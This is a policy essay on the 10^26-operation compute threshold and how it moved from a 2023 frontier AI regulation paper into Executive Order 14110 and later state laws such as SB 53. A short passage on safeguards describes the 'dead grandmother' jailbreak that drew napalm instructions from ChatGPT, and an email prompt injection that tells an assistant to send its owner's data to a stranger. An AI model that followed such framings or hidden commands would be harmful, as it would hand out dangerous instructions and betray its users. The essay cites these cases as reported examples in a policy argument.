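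The biology and cluster limits have no counterpart in the regulation paper. The general limit differs slightly, because the paper counts only floating-point operations and the order also counts operations on integers (whole numbers). Almost all AI training used floating-point arithmetic at the time, but a developer could have avoided a floating-point limit by switching to integers. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, later advised European regulators to count operations of every kind. If the order's drafters started from the paper's figure, someone considered which operations to count before using it.

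The interim rule covered "any model" above the compute threshold, so a company could tell whether it had to report without first deciding whether its model was dangerous.

### What 10²⁶ operations amounts to

Engineers often estimate a language model's training compute with a simple rule. Running one token (a word or piece of a word) through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more, so the total is:

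training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 1 trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, would just cross the threshold:

6 × 10¹² × (1.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁶

A model with 70 billion parameters would be large enough for the order's definition, but it would need about 240 trillion training tokens to reach the compute threshold, which is very unlikely. The interim rule was therefore much narrower than the definition's parameter count suggests.

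Developers can also calculate compute from their hardware. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who had given feedback on the regulation paper, did this in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* for the H100, which was then Nvidia's newest AI chip. He assumed that each chip could perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, that a well-run project would achieve 40% of this, and that each chip would cost $2 an hour. He then added 50% for bugs and other failures.

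| | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chip-hours | 3.47 million | 34.7 million |
| Cost at $2 an hour | $6.9 million | $69 million |
| Cost with half again for failures | $10.4 million | $104 million |

Clark estimated that 10²⁶ operations on the older A100 chip would cost $119 million, before any allowance for failures. Heim and Koessler put the cost at about $70 million, using a rental price they called optimistic and leaving out staff and earlier experiments. All of these figures are close to the estimate in the regulation paper. But the cost falls as chips improve. Heim and Koessler cite research in which the number of operations a dollar buys from AI chips doubled every 2.1 years. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost about $37 million three years later.

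A cluster at the order's limit would reach the model threshold in about 11.6 days at full speed, or 29 days at Clark's 40% efficiency. By his figure for the H100's speed, such a cluster would contain about 50,000 chips. Nvidia's data sheet lists a speed twice as high, based on a shortcut that generally doesn't help with training. At that speed, 25,000 chips would be enough. The order specifies capacity "for training AI", which favours the larger number of chips, but a company could have disputed that interpretation.

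A smaller cluster can reach the same total by running for longer. At 40% efficiency, 10,000 H100s would take about 145 days. The domestic reporting rule would cover the resulting model, even though the cluster would be below the separate limit for clusters. The interim rule for foreign customers of American cloud companies covered a model only if its training both exceeded 10²⁶ operations and used a cluster at the 10²⁰ limit. A foreign customer could therefore have trained a model above the compute threshold on 10,000 chips and stayed outside the rule.

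Journalists sometimes confused the order's threshold for models, which counts total operations, with its limit for computing clusters, which measures operations per second. *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, an Associated Press report published by KSL, describes 10²⁶ as operations per second. That speed is a million times the cluster limit, and a machine running at it would reach the model threshold in one second.

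### Whether the drafters took the number from the paper

Anderljung and colleagues chose 10²⁶ as an example of an amount above anything used before. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes 10²⁶ as roughly five times the training compute of GPT-4, which puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ and makes 10²⁶ the next power of ten. An official who wanted a round number above all existing models could have reached 10²⁶ from the same public estimates without reading their paper.

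The White House already had a reason to look for a compute threshold. The July commitments that applied to particular models covered only models "more powerful" than those already released. That wording was too vague for a legal reporting requirement, but a compute figure could make it precise. An official who converted that wording into operations and rounded up would have arrived at 10²⁶.

People with other aims chose very different numbers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists proposals of 10²¹ by Miotti and Wasil, 10²³ by Bilge, 10²⁴ by Trager and others, and 10²⁵ by the campaign group PauseAI. The lowest is 100,000 times smaller than the order's threshold. Robert Trager co-wrote the regulation paper, so not all of its authors stayed with 10²⁶. Experts had no agreed figure for the order's drafters to adopt, but most of these proposals would have covered models already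 in use. A government that wanted to leave existing models alone could realistically choose only 10²⁶, 10²⁷ or a less round number in between.

The order's other limits are further evidence that the 10²⁶ threshold was not simply copied. Whoever wrote the cluster limit knew about network speeds and the capacity of large data centres, and set it so that a cluster could train a model at the threshold in about a month. That person or group could easily have supplied the 10²⁶ figure too, as could whoever proposed a limit for biology a thousand times lower than the general one. RAND, a research organisation that reportedly had a role in the drafting, is one possible source of this expertise.

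The shared figure of 10²⁶ is weak evidence that the order's drafters borrowed it from the paper. Suppose that a drafter who relied on the paper had a 90% chance of choosing 10²⁶, and one who had never seen it had a 50% chance. These percentages are guesses, but the second cannot be very low when there were so few natural choices. The likelihood ratio is then 1.8, which would raise a 30% probability of borrowing to about 44%. An earlier memo or draft with the same figure would make the increase smaller.

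The decision to use a compute threshold at all is better evidence of influence. Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that the literature was still scarce. They named only four works that discussed compute as a point of control for AI and suggested thresholds, and the regulation paper was one of the two from 2023. The other, by Janet Egan and Heim, proposed checks on the customers of cloud companies, which is closer to the order's rule on foreign customers. Heim had given feedback on the regulation paper, and he and several of its authors worked at GovAI, so he may have known this group's work best. Even so, a drafter looking for published arguments for a compute threshold in the summer of 2023 would have found few, and the regulation paper would have been one of them.

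Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face told the Associated Press that the metric had emerged in "good faith" ahead of the order. That suggests a wider discussion, in which the paper was probably one of several sources of the recommendation to use compute. It may well have helped make a threshold seem reasonable to officials. The figure is weak evidence that they used the paper. The order's phrase about deception and obfuscation is stronger evidence, because drafters had an obvious way to arrive at the number but not the phrase.

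### Compute as a stand-in for danger

Regulators care about compute because of its connection to danger, which Heim and Koessler describe as a series of correlations. Models trained with more compute tend to have lower loss, meaning they make smaller errors in predicting their training data or similar text. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to be riskier because people can misuse them for more things and will rely on them more.

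None of these correlations is perfect. Some abilities worsened as models grew, though several recovered in still larger models. The risk from an ability also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler therefore called compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, even though they support thresholds.

The 2023 papers give mostly practical reasons for using a compute threshold. Large training runs are so expensive that developers plan them carefully and know roughly how much compute a model will use before they begin. A cloud company could help a regulator check the total without seeing the model's design or data. A developer can train a model to score badly on a test without making it less able, but usually can't cut the compute without weakening the model. Because compute costs money, a high threshold also leaves out most universities and small companies.

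Other regulators use similar filters. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, an online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU has to assess the risks it poses to society. A platform with 44 million users may be just as harmful, but regulators can easily check the number of users and use it to decide where to look first.

Particular abilities can also improve abruptly as compute increases. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3 had almost no success at addition, subtraction and multiplication until performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps are an illusion created by scoring. If a test gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right, a model can improve steadily without its score rising.

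Anderljung and colleagues replied that the exact result is often what matters, such as whether a self-driving car crashes or a sum is right. They added that even if a smoother measure would have predicted the jump, nobody knows in advance which measure to use. This makes it harder to choose a threshold. The figure of 10²⁶ operations marked only the point beyond which nobody had any experience, and nobody had found that models became dangerous there.

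Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who led the AI company Cohere's research arm, became a prominent critic of these thresholds. In a July 2024 paper quoted by KSL, she wrote that there was "no clear scientific support" for using such metrics as a proxy for risk, and that the thresholds then in force were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker also co-wrote the regulation paper. The two positions may be consistent, because authorship did not imply agreement with every claim and the paper never firmly recommended a threshold.

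Part of her objection was that a threshold may quickly go out of date. Heim and Koessler agreed that this was a problem but thought she had misunderstood what the thresholds were for. In their view, a compute threshold should only identify the models that deserve a closer look, and tests of the model itself should determine what precautions its developer must take. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI (2024)* likewise warns against using compute to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead, and praises the order and the EU's AI Act for mostly avoiding this.

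That reply works well when the threshold is used to trigger scrutiny, because a harmless model that crosses 10²⁶ operations leads only to an unnecessary report and takes up some of an official's time. It works less well when the threshold is used to exempt models, because nobody looks more closely at a dangerous model below it. The drug-discovery system took under six hours to propose tens of thousands of toxic molecules, and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used very little compute compared with a leading language model. Heim and Koessler would leave such narrow systems to other rules, which helps only if those rules exist.

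The order's biology threshold of 10²³ operations was meant to fill part of that gap. Heim and Koessler were unsure that it made sense. Specialised biological tools generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, so many more organisations could build them, and researchers know less about how these tools' abilities grow with compute. Data quality may matter more than compute. It is also hard to say how much biological data makes a model "primarily" biological. By July 2024, researchers had estimated that one model met the threshold.

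Jernite raised a different problem, that a model's effect on society depends on how many people use it. A popular product built on a model below the threshold could do more harm than a little-used experimental model above it. Regulators could add the number of users as a second test, but nobody knows that number before release.

The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz objected from the other side, asking what would happen if a model of that size were needed to "cure cancer". This was a weak argument against the order, which let a company train such a model as long as it reported what it was doing. It would work better against a licence or a ban. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, accepted that the thresholds did not capture exactly what regulators wanted but called this "a poor argument" for doing nothing.

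*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence (2024)* points out that reporting gives a government records of who is using large amounts of compute, and that those records could become a prime target for spies.

### What counts as training

The order did not specify which operations counted toward the total. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, the large initial run on broad data. Developers then fine-tune the model and use other methods, which together can improve it as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much compute as pre-training, though Heim and Koessler knew of one large model for which it took 14%. They argued that excluding fine-tuning would make little difference to the total and would spare companies from recalculating it for every new version.

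The introductory text of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, says that the total includes fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. If a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training and 2 × 10²⁵ for later improvements, the European method gives a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is above the American threshold. Heim and Koessler's method gives a total below the threshold because it leaves out the later improvements.

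Heim and Koessler's argument also depended on how developers trained models in 2024. Companies have since spent much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training software rewards good results. Companies also let models do more computation while answering a question, which can improve the answer without adding to training compute. Heim and Koessler had acknowledged that pre-training might become less important. If it does, regulators can infer less about what a model can do from a threshold based on pre-training.

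### A threshold that changes over time

As computing gets cheaper, more companies can afford to reach the fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Better methods also let developers produce equally capable models with fewer operations, so a dangerous model is more likely to fall below the threshold.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that better algorithms for language models are equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, a developer could have matched a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 by using about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in January 2025, when Trump revoked the order, or 10²⁵ in the spring of 2026.

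Anderljung and colleagues anticipated this and suggested that a formula could lower the threshold as new models did better on standard benchmarks. They compared it to the way American laws adjust sums of money for inflation. The order contained no formula and left the secretary free to move the threshold in either direction, "as needed on a regular basis". A formula would have adjusted the threshold automatically, but officials would first have had to agree on the benchmarks, and developers could then have tried to influence the scores.

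Heim and Koessler give several reasons why a threshold may also need to be raised. Regulators may learn that models just above it are safe, or society may become better at defending itself. If too many small companies cross the threshold, the government may not be able to review all their reports properly. Another proposal is to measure "effective compute", which adjusts the total for improvements in algorithms, but researchers have not agreed on how to calculate it.

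Clark's figures show why the regulation paper's suggested requirements for open models below the threshold might matter. If a company published the weights of a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, another group could take the model past the threshold with 10²⁵ more, for about $10 million instead of $104 million. The order did not set a lower threshold for open models, and its text does not say whether the second group would have to count the first company's operations. If the group didn't have to, neither it nor the company would have to report. A drafter working closely from the paper's appendix would have seen this problem described a few paragraphs after the figure of 10²⁶.

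### The European threshold

The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024 with a threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a tenth of the American figure. European legislators had access to the same public compute estimates as the order's drafters but wanted to include the leading models of the day. Heim and Koessler reported that by July 2024 one model available in Europe, Inflection-2, had officially exceeded the threshold. GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2.5 were also above it, according to outside estimates.

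| | Regulation paper | Executive order | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | 10²⁶, as an example | 10²⁶, until Commerce set its own | 10²⁵ |
| Effect of crossing it | Regulators could treat the model as potentially dangerous | The company reports to the government | The law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk" |
| Known models above it in mid-2024 | None | None | At least one, and probably several |
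| Way out for a harmless model | Not specified | None in the interim rule | The developer can show that the model poses no systemic risk |
| How the figure changes | Perhaps by a formula | The Commerce Secretary updates it | The European Commission amends it |

Crossing the European threshold has greater consequences. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as its data and number of users. Clark predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected, because many had already spent more than $10 million on a training run and very few had spent $100 million.

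The order's use of 10²⁶ would be no evidence of borrowing if every government that considered a compute threshold had settled on that figure, but the EU chose a lower one. Its choice shows that officials had to decide whether to cover existing models. In the United States, the White House and the companies had made that decision in the July commitments.

### Which models crossed the line

No publicly known model had crossed 10²⁶ operations when *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* appeared in February 2025, a few weeks after Trump revoked the order. The general threshold therefore applied to no known finished model during the nearly 15 months the order was in force, though some companies may have crossed it without saying so. The order also called for reports on training that was under way or planned, and the Associated Press reported in 2024 that some companies had probably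 begun to build models of that size.

Models took longer to reach the threshold than the trend suggested. According to Heim and Koessler, the compute used to train notable models had grown about fourfold each year since 2010. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and at that rate the largest training run would have grown fivefold, to 10²⁶ operations, by about October 2023, when Biden signed the order. GPT-4's successors may have taken longer because it was well ahead of most models of its time.

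If growth had continued from GPT-4 at the same rate, the largest training runs of late 2026 would use several times 10²⁷ operations. This extrapolation does not show how many models are above 10²⁶. Many developers do not publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it from a model's size and data or from the chips the developer is known to have used.

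## Reporting, licensing and enforcement: what was asked for and what was adopted

A compute threshold only determines which models rules apply to. In the regulation paper, Anderljung and colleagues called for safety standards that a regulator could enforce, and thought that developers might eventually need a government licence to release a frontier model, and perhaps to train one. President Biden's order required companies to report on such models but gave no official the power to block their training or release.

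### The case for government duties

Anderljung and colleagues argued that frontier models pose three problems that most software rules are not designed to handle: dangerous capabilities appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a released model, and models spread quickly.

A model's overall performance is fairly predictable, but particular abilities can appear suddenly. Language models, for example, suddenly became able to unscramble words, answer questions in Farsi and do modular arithmetic. If an ability to help with weapons can appear in the same way, it may go unnoticed unless the rules require thorough testing before release.

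Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, whom Anderljung and colleagues cite, called these sudden abilities a "mirage" produced by the way researchers score tests. Suppose, for example, that a test asks for five-digit answers and gives credit only when every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time would get about 3% of the answers right (0.5⁵). If it gradually improved to 80% and then 95% per digit, its score would rise to 33% and then 77%, which could look like a sudden leap from almost nothing.

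Anderljung and colleagues replied that exact answers often matter and that nobody knows in advance which smoother measure to use. For example, a wrong sum might be scored by how close the number is or by how many mistakes the model made in the working, and the two measures could lead to different forecasts.

The objection is a good reason not to treat the leaps as mysterious, but the paper's premise doesn't depend on them. Users also discover new abilities in released models, for instance through better prompts. A model can do much better with a calculator and a search engine. Years after GPT-3 came out, a user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. A regulator who fully accepted the mirage argument would still have reason to require tests before and after release.

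The paper's next premise is that safeguards on released models often fail. In a January 2024 article for Lawfare, Markus Anderljung and Anton Korinek, two of its authors, described how ChatGPT gave a user instructions for making napalm when asked to pretend to be the user's dead grandmother telling a bedtime story about it. Attackers can also hide commands in material that a model reads, such as text in an email that tells an AI assistant to send its owner's private data to a stranger.

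Critics thought the model was the wrong place to look for safety. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *AI safety not model property* (2024), compared making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for bad things. Anderljung and colleagues partly agreed, writing that the same copywriting ability can serve an advertiser or a propagandist, that the developer often cannot tell which, and that nearly every attempt to stop bad uses also hinders good ones.

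The disagreement is over how governments should respond. If harm depends on how AI is used, governments can regulate its use, with rules for hospitals, courts and power stations. Anderljung and colleagues thought such rules valuable but incomplete, because a regulator can inspect a hospital but not a criminal gang or a hostile government. Their argument is strongest for harms that a few people could cause on a huge scale, and much weaker for ordinary fraud or discrimination, where existing law can usually be enforced against the person responsible.

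The last premise is that dangerous abilities will not stay with the company that developed them. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one cost far less, so many more people could misuse a model than could build one. The paper gives several examples of models spreading quickly.

| Original model | What followed | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's LLaMA | Users posted its weights online, against Meta's terms | 1 week |
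| OpenAI's ChatGPT | Stanford researchers spent under $600 on an imitation, Alpaca | 3 months |
| OpenAI's GPT-3 | DeepMind developed Gopher, which did better on many tests | 7 months |
| DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 | Researchers released a similarly capable open model, OpenFold | 2 years |

Only the LLaMA case involved a developer losing control of its model. In the other cases, competitors or academics built similar models, and Alpaca did not match the model it imitated. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that their examples were not necessarily typical and that some of the copying was harmless or useful.

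Many programmers see that copying as a benefit. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Jeremy Howard (2023) objected to the word "proliferation", which people usually apply to nuclear weapons, and pointed out that copying software is normally called sharing. He argued that most people would use powerful models to create and protect, and that many outside experts would find more flaws than a few employees could.

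Anderljung and colleagues called open models an important public good but wanted an exception for dangerous ones. They compared this to how security researchers keep a software flaw secret until the company has fixed it. The comparison is imperfect because a company can often fix a flaw in weeks, but preparing a society for a new biological threat may take years, so a temporary restriction on a model could become permanent.

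The dispute continued in the summer of 2026. According to Simon Willison's weblog, Anthropic warned that people might misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. Anthropic also said it had never advocated a ban on open weights.

### Standards, visibility and compliance

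The paper proposed three building blocks: safety standards, information for regulators, and ways to make companies comply. Developers, researchers and civil society would help write the standards, which could later become law. Governments could speed this up by funding research, giving academics access to computing power, and requiring that the AI systems they buy be tested.

Anderljung and colleagues called the second building block "regulatory visibility". A regulator that does not know who is training what may regulate the wrong companies or write rules that do not work. Anderljung and colleagues suggested voluntary disclosure, compulsory reports, audits and legal protection for whistleblowers. The compulsory reports would resemble the financial reports that American companies have had to file since the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Because such reports would be worth stealing, the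 group advised governments to collect only the information they clearly needed and to limit how long they kept it and how many people saw it.

Anderljung and colleagues thought that self-regulation and voluntary certification, the mildest options for compliance, would probably not be enough. A supervisory authority could go further by publicly naming companies that broke the rules, fining them or shutting them out of the market. The paper did not settle whether the authority should be a new agency or an existing one.

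A licence lets the government check a company before a violation occurs, rather than fine it afterwards. The paper discussed a licence to deploy a model widely, similar to the approval a drug needs before sale, and a separate licence to develop one. Approval at the development stage is less common but exists. In the United States, experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone can test them, and most people who possess certain dangerous pathogens must register, assess their security and accept inspections.

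Anderljung and colleagues considered a development licence for several reasons. Thieves can steal a model before its release, and a company may use a model internally or show it to paid testers long before the public sees it. Some companies might sell only what their best model produces and never release the model itself. To get the licence, a company might have to protect its model against theft and assess the risks before starting a training run.

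The paper supports licensing only conditionally, calling it "only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities", where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other approaches seem inadequate. Licensing could have been an excessive burden for the models of 2023. According to the paper, governments could immediately encourage standards and consider ways to get more information.

Anderljung and colleagues also conceded that regulation could go wrong. Rules made too early might stay fixed while the technology changed, or slow safety research. Officials who knew less than the companies might end up serving the companies' interests, which economists call regulatory capture. They suggested making regulators wait before taking industry jobs, rotating staff between roles, and consulting independent experts. To discourage companies from moving abroad, they proposed applying the rules to any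 model that people in a country can use, wherever its developer is based.

### The dispute over licensing

Licensing was already controversial when the paper came out. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had asked Congress for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, had also called for licensing. An official who favoured licensing that summer could have got the idea from either of them rather than from the paper.

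Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, criticised these earlier proposals on 10 June, nearly a month before the paper appeared. They argued that malicious developers would ignore a licensing law. They also argued that governments could monitor data centres for large training runs, but would have to monitor more and more data centres as training became cheaper. The compute needed to train an image classifier to a given standard had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019.

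Kapoor and Narayanan's main example was Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models. Training it took 384 of Nvidia's A100 chips 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. At the hourly rates they quoted, $1.44 to $4.10, that would cost about $800,000 to $2.3 million. They estimated less than $1 million because bulk customers pay less. Jack Clark later put the cost of 10²⁶ operations on the same kind of chip at $119 million, so training Falcon probably took about a hundredth of that many operations or less. A licensing requirement limited to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would not have covered it.

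Kapoor and Narayanan had considered such a limit and thought it would provide "a few years of time" at most. Anderljung and colleagues had a similar concern, and wrote that if millions of people could afford to build frontier models, governments might do better to regulate use and prepare defences. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how useful a delay would be. A few years might be valuable if society used them to improve its screening of DNA orders or fix vulnerable software, but would otherwise be a poor reason to create a permanent licensing agency.

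Howard was criticizing the paper itself. Two of its authors, Anderljung and Jade Leung, had sent him drafts, and his essay began as a "red team review" of their proposal. He published it on 10 July, four days after the paper came out. Another author, Yonadav Shavit, helped him strengthen his argument, and the paper thanks Howard for his feedback.

Howard argued that nobody can guarantee the safety of a general-purpose tool, so a regulator that insists on safety will push companies to keep the full model private and offer the public a restricted service. But the company's employees will still have the full model, which is much more powerful. If AI becomes as important as the paper warns, everyone who wants power will try to steal such a model, build one or take over an organisation that has one. Howard thought the resulting imbalance could make a few groups more powerful than any state and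 end in violence. In his view, a licensing board would add to the danger by deciding who could have the technology.

Howard preferred to regulate use. A person who does harm with a general-purpose tool is normally liable, rather than its maker. He also wanted companies to disclose when they connected AI to sensitive infrastructure, and governments to protect equipment such as machines that print DNA. He thought that developing a model could not be harmful in itself, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. This last argument is weak, because a company can use a model internally, or have it stolen, before releasing it. That is why the paper considered rules on development.

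"Frontier AI Regulation" acknowledges the danger of concentrated power but does not resolve it. Anderljung and colleagues suggested government support for wide access to low-risk systems and powers to prevent abuses of market dominance. In their Lawfare article, Anderljung and Korinek added subsidies for smaller developers and the use of antitrust law. These measures would help companies that want to compete, but they do not answer Howard's main point that whoever holds the full model has an advantage over everyone else, including the regulator. Anderljung and colleagues also asked what checks would stop a government from abusing its own powers over AI, but left the question for others.

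Howard's position has a similar gap. If he is right that a widely available model could be very powerful, the protection he proposes depends on defenders using the model faster than attackers do. He gave software security as a precedent, but patching a computer is much easier than immunising a population.

Critics' two main complaints were that licensing would be unenforceable and that it would concentrate power. Both could be true, even though a licence that nobody can enforce should not keep competitors out. Honest small companies might obey the law while criminals ignored it, which would help criminals and the largest companies at everyone else's expense.

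Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warned that a single AI regulator could duplicate or contradict the many agencies that already had authority over AI, and that a phrase like "dangerous capabilities" would be hard to turn into a rule. It preferred outside audits under government oversight and reports of harmful incidents, which would let officials check companies' claims without hiring a large staff.

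Several of licensing's opponents thus supported some form of disclosure. *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz* also favoured reporting requirements for frontier models, although it said the order had introduced them "imperfectly". In 2023 officials could hear people who disagreed about most other things recommend collecting more information.

### What the order adopted

The reporting duties in Executive Order 14110 applied to companies that were developing a potential dual-use foundation model or had shown an intent to develop one. They had to report current and planned training and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and possessed the model's weights, how they secured the weights, and the model's red-team test results. Anyone with a large enough computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

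| Regulation paper | Executive order |
|---|---|
| Develop safety standards with outside experts | NIST writes guidelines, with no general duty to follow them |
| Consider compulsory reports to regulators | Required for the largest models and clusters |
| Consider compulsory audits | Not required of developers |
| Consider protection for whistleblowers | Not among the reporting duties |
| Consider a supervisory authority with power to punish unsafe conduct | None |
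| Consider a licence to release a model, and perhaps to train one | None |

Biden based the reporting duties on the Defense Production Act, a national-defence law from 1950. The order accordingly describes their purpose in terms of supply, as ensuring the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". One section of the Act lets the government demand information from companies to assess the industries that defence depends on, and a company that wilfully refuses can face criminal penalties. But the section does not let officials ban a product because the information is alarming.

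Anderljung and Korinek made the same point about two months after Biden signed the order. They wrote that it was "not clear" what the government could do if the Commerce Department learned that a company was about to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. They mentioned the president's emergency powers, the Federal Trade Commission's authority over unfair business practices and the Energy Department's authority over weapons-related technology, none of which was designed for this purpose. They called the reporting duties an important first step, but still wanted a licensing system and a new federal regulator, possibly within the Commerce Department. For the riskiest models, they suggested that companies should have to show that a model was safe enough, rather than the regulator having to prove that it was not.

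Others also concluded that the order restricted little. *On the Executive Order*, a 2023 commentary, summarised the rule as letting companies do what they liked provided they told the government. O'Reilly's *Preliminary Thoughts on the White House Executive Order on AI* complained that the order would have no effect on existing services such as ChatGPT. Narayanan and Kapoor, who had opposed licensing, were more pleased. In *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, written with Rishi Bommasani, they called the order "good news on paper" for open AI development.

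The lack of a general licensing system for AI in Executive Order 14110 is poor evidence against the paper's influence. Creating one would almost certainly have required a law from Congress, so the order's drafters would have had to leave it out whether or not the paper had influenced them.

Biden could have told an agency to draft a licensing bill, and his failure to do so is slight evidence against the papers' influence. But he did request something similar for AI models that might create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The order directed the Secretary of Homeland Security to report on these models within 180 days, with recommendations for "regulating or overseeing" their training, release and use, including requirements for safety evaluations. The White House was evidently willing to consider stronger rules for some dangerous models.

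The executive order also fits the paper's timetable. Anderljung and colleagues had recommended standards and visibility first, with licensing later if the evidence justified it, and Biden adopted those first two building blocks. This match is weak evidence of influence, because standards and visibility were also the two that a president could most easily adopt on his own. The order would probably have looked the same without the paper.

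The order requires companies to report who holds a model's weights and where their large computing clusters are. "Frontier AI Regulation", by Anderljung and colleagues, discusses reporting in general terms and never asks for either detail. The July commitments had already included protecting unreleased weights, and a national security official would want to know where the largest clusters were. The paper may have strengthened the case for compulsory reports, but the drafters must have found much of the detail elsewhere.

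The order's rules on DNA are closer to what both Anderljung and colleagues and their critics wanted. The order set up a system to encourage companies that make DNA to screen customers' orders for dangerous sequences, and directed agencies that fund biological research to require their grant recipients to buy from companies that do so. Anderljung and colleagues had recommended screening as a complement to regulating models, while Howard thought protecting equipment like DNA synthesizers was better than regulating models.

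### From the first reports to the revocation

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to impose the reporting duties. The next day the White House announced that the department had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers of the most powerful systems to report, including on their safety tests. No known model had yet crossed the threshold, so any reports were probably mainly about planned or current training.

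In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule. It kept the 10²⁶-operation threshold for models and required quarterly reports from companies training such a model or planning to within six months. The bureau could then send further questions, which the company would have to answer within 30 days. The bureau expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. It had tested the questions in a pilot survey earlier that year.

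The proposed rule still covered only information. The bureau did not propose to approve models or penalise companies for releasing dangerous ones. It invited public comments until October but had not issued a final rule when the administration changed.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office, along with many of Biden's other actions. Three days later he ordered officials to review what agencies had done under the revoked order and to suspend or rescind anything that conflicted with his policy of promoting American dominance in AI. The proposed rule never took effect.

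The reporting duty was easy to remove because Congress had never enacted it. The lack of legislation had also kept licensing out of the order, and it left the order's other provisions easy to revoke. Anderljung and colleagues had not proposed relying on an executive order, and the enforceable regime they proposed would have needed legislation to last.

### The state laws

Unlike Biden, state legislatures could create new duties for companies and penalties for ignoring them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble the Californian law.

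| | Executive order | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Companies with the main duties | Any company above the threshold | Those with annual revenue above $500 million | Those with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Published safety framework | No | Yes | Yes |
| Time to report a serious incident | No duty | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
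| Maximum civil penalty | None in the order | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Licence needed to release a model | No | No | No |
| Position in December 2026 | Revoked | In effect since 1 January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The order uses the same figure and also mentions integer operations. Unlike the order, SB 53 states that the total includes later fine-tuning and other substantial changes, so a company cannot stay below the threshold by counting only the first stage of training.

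SB 53 also lists dangers similar to those in the order. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The order and the regulation paper also list weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control in the same sequence.

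This makes it likely that the Californian drafters used the order, another text based on it, or both. It is much weaker evidence that they used the regulation paper directly. SB 53 omits the distinctive words about "deception" and "obfuscation", and an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had already used the 10²⁶ threshold. In the findings at the start of SB 53, the legislature credits a state working group on frontier models, not the order or either of the 2023 papers.

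SB 53 nevertheless comes closer to the paper's second building block than the order does. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using models inside the company. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, as Anderljung and colleagues had suggested. The attorney general can sue a company that breaks the rules, including one that does not follow its own framework.

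The paper's definition of frontier AI includes nothing like the revenue test. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argued that laws should cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. SB 53 combines the two approaches, using a compute threshold to decide which models count and a revenue threshold to decide which developers have the heaviest duties. A small company with a very large model therefore has fewer obligations. That protects new companies but assumes they are less likely to build something dangerous.

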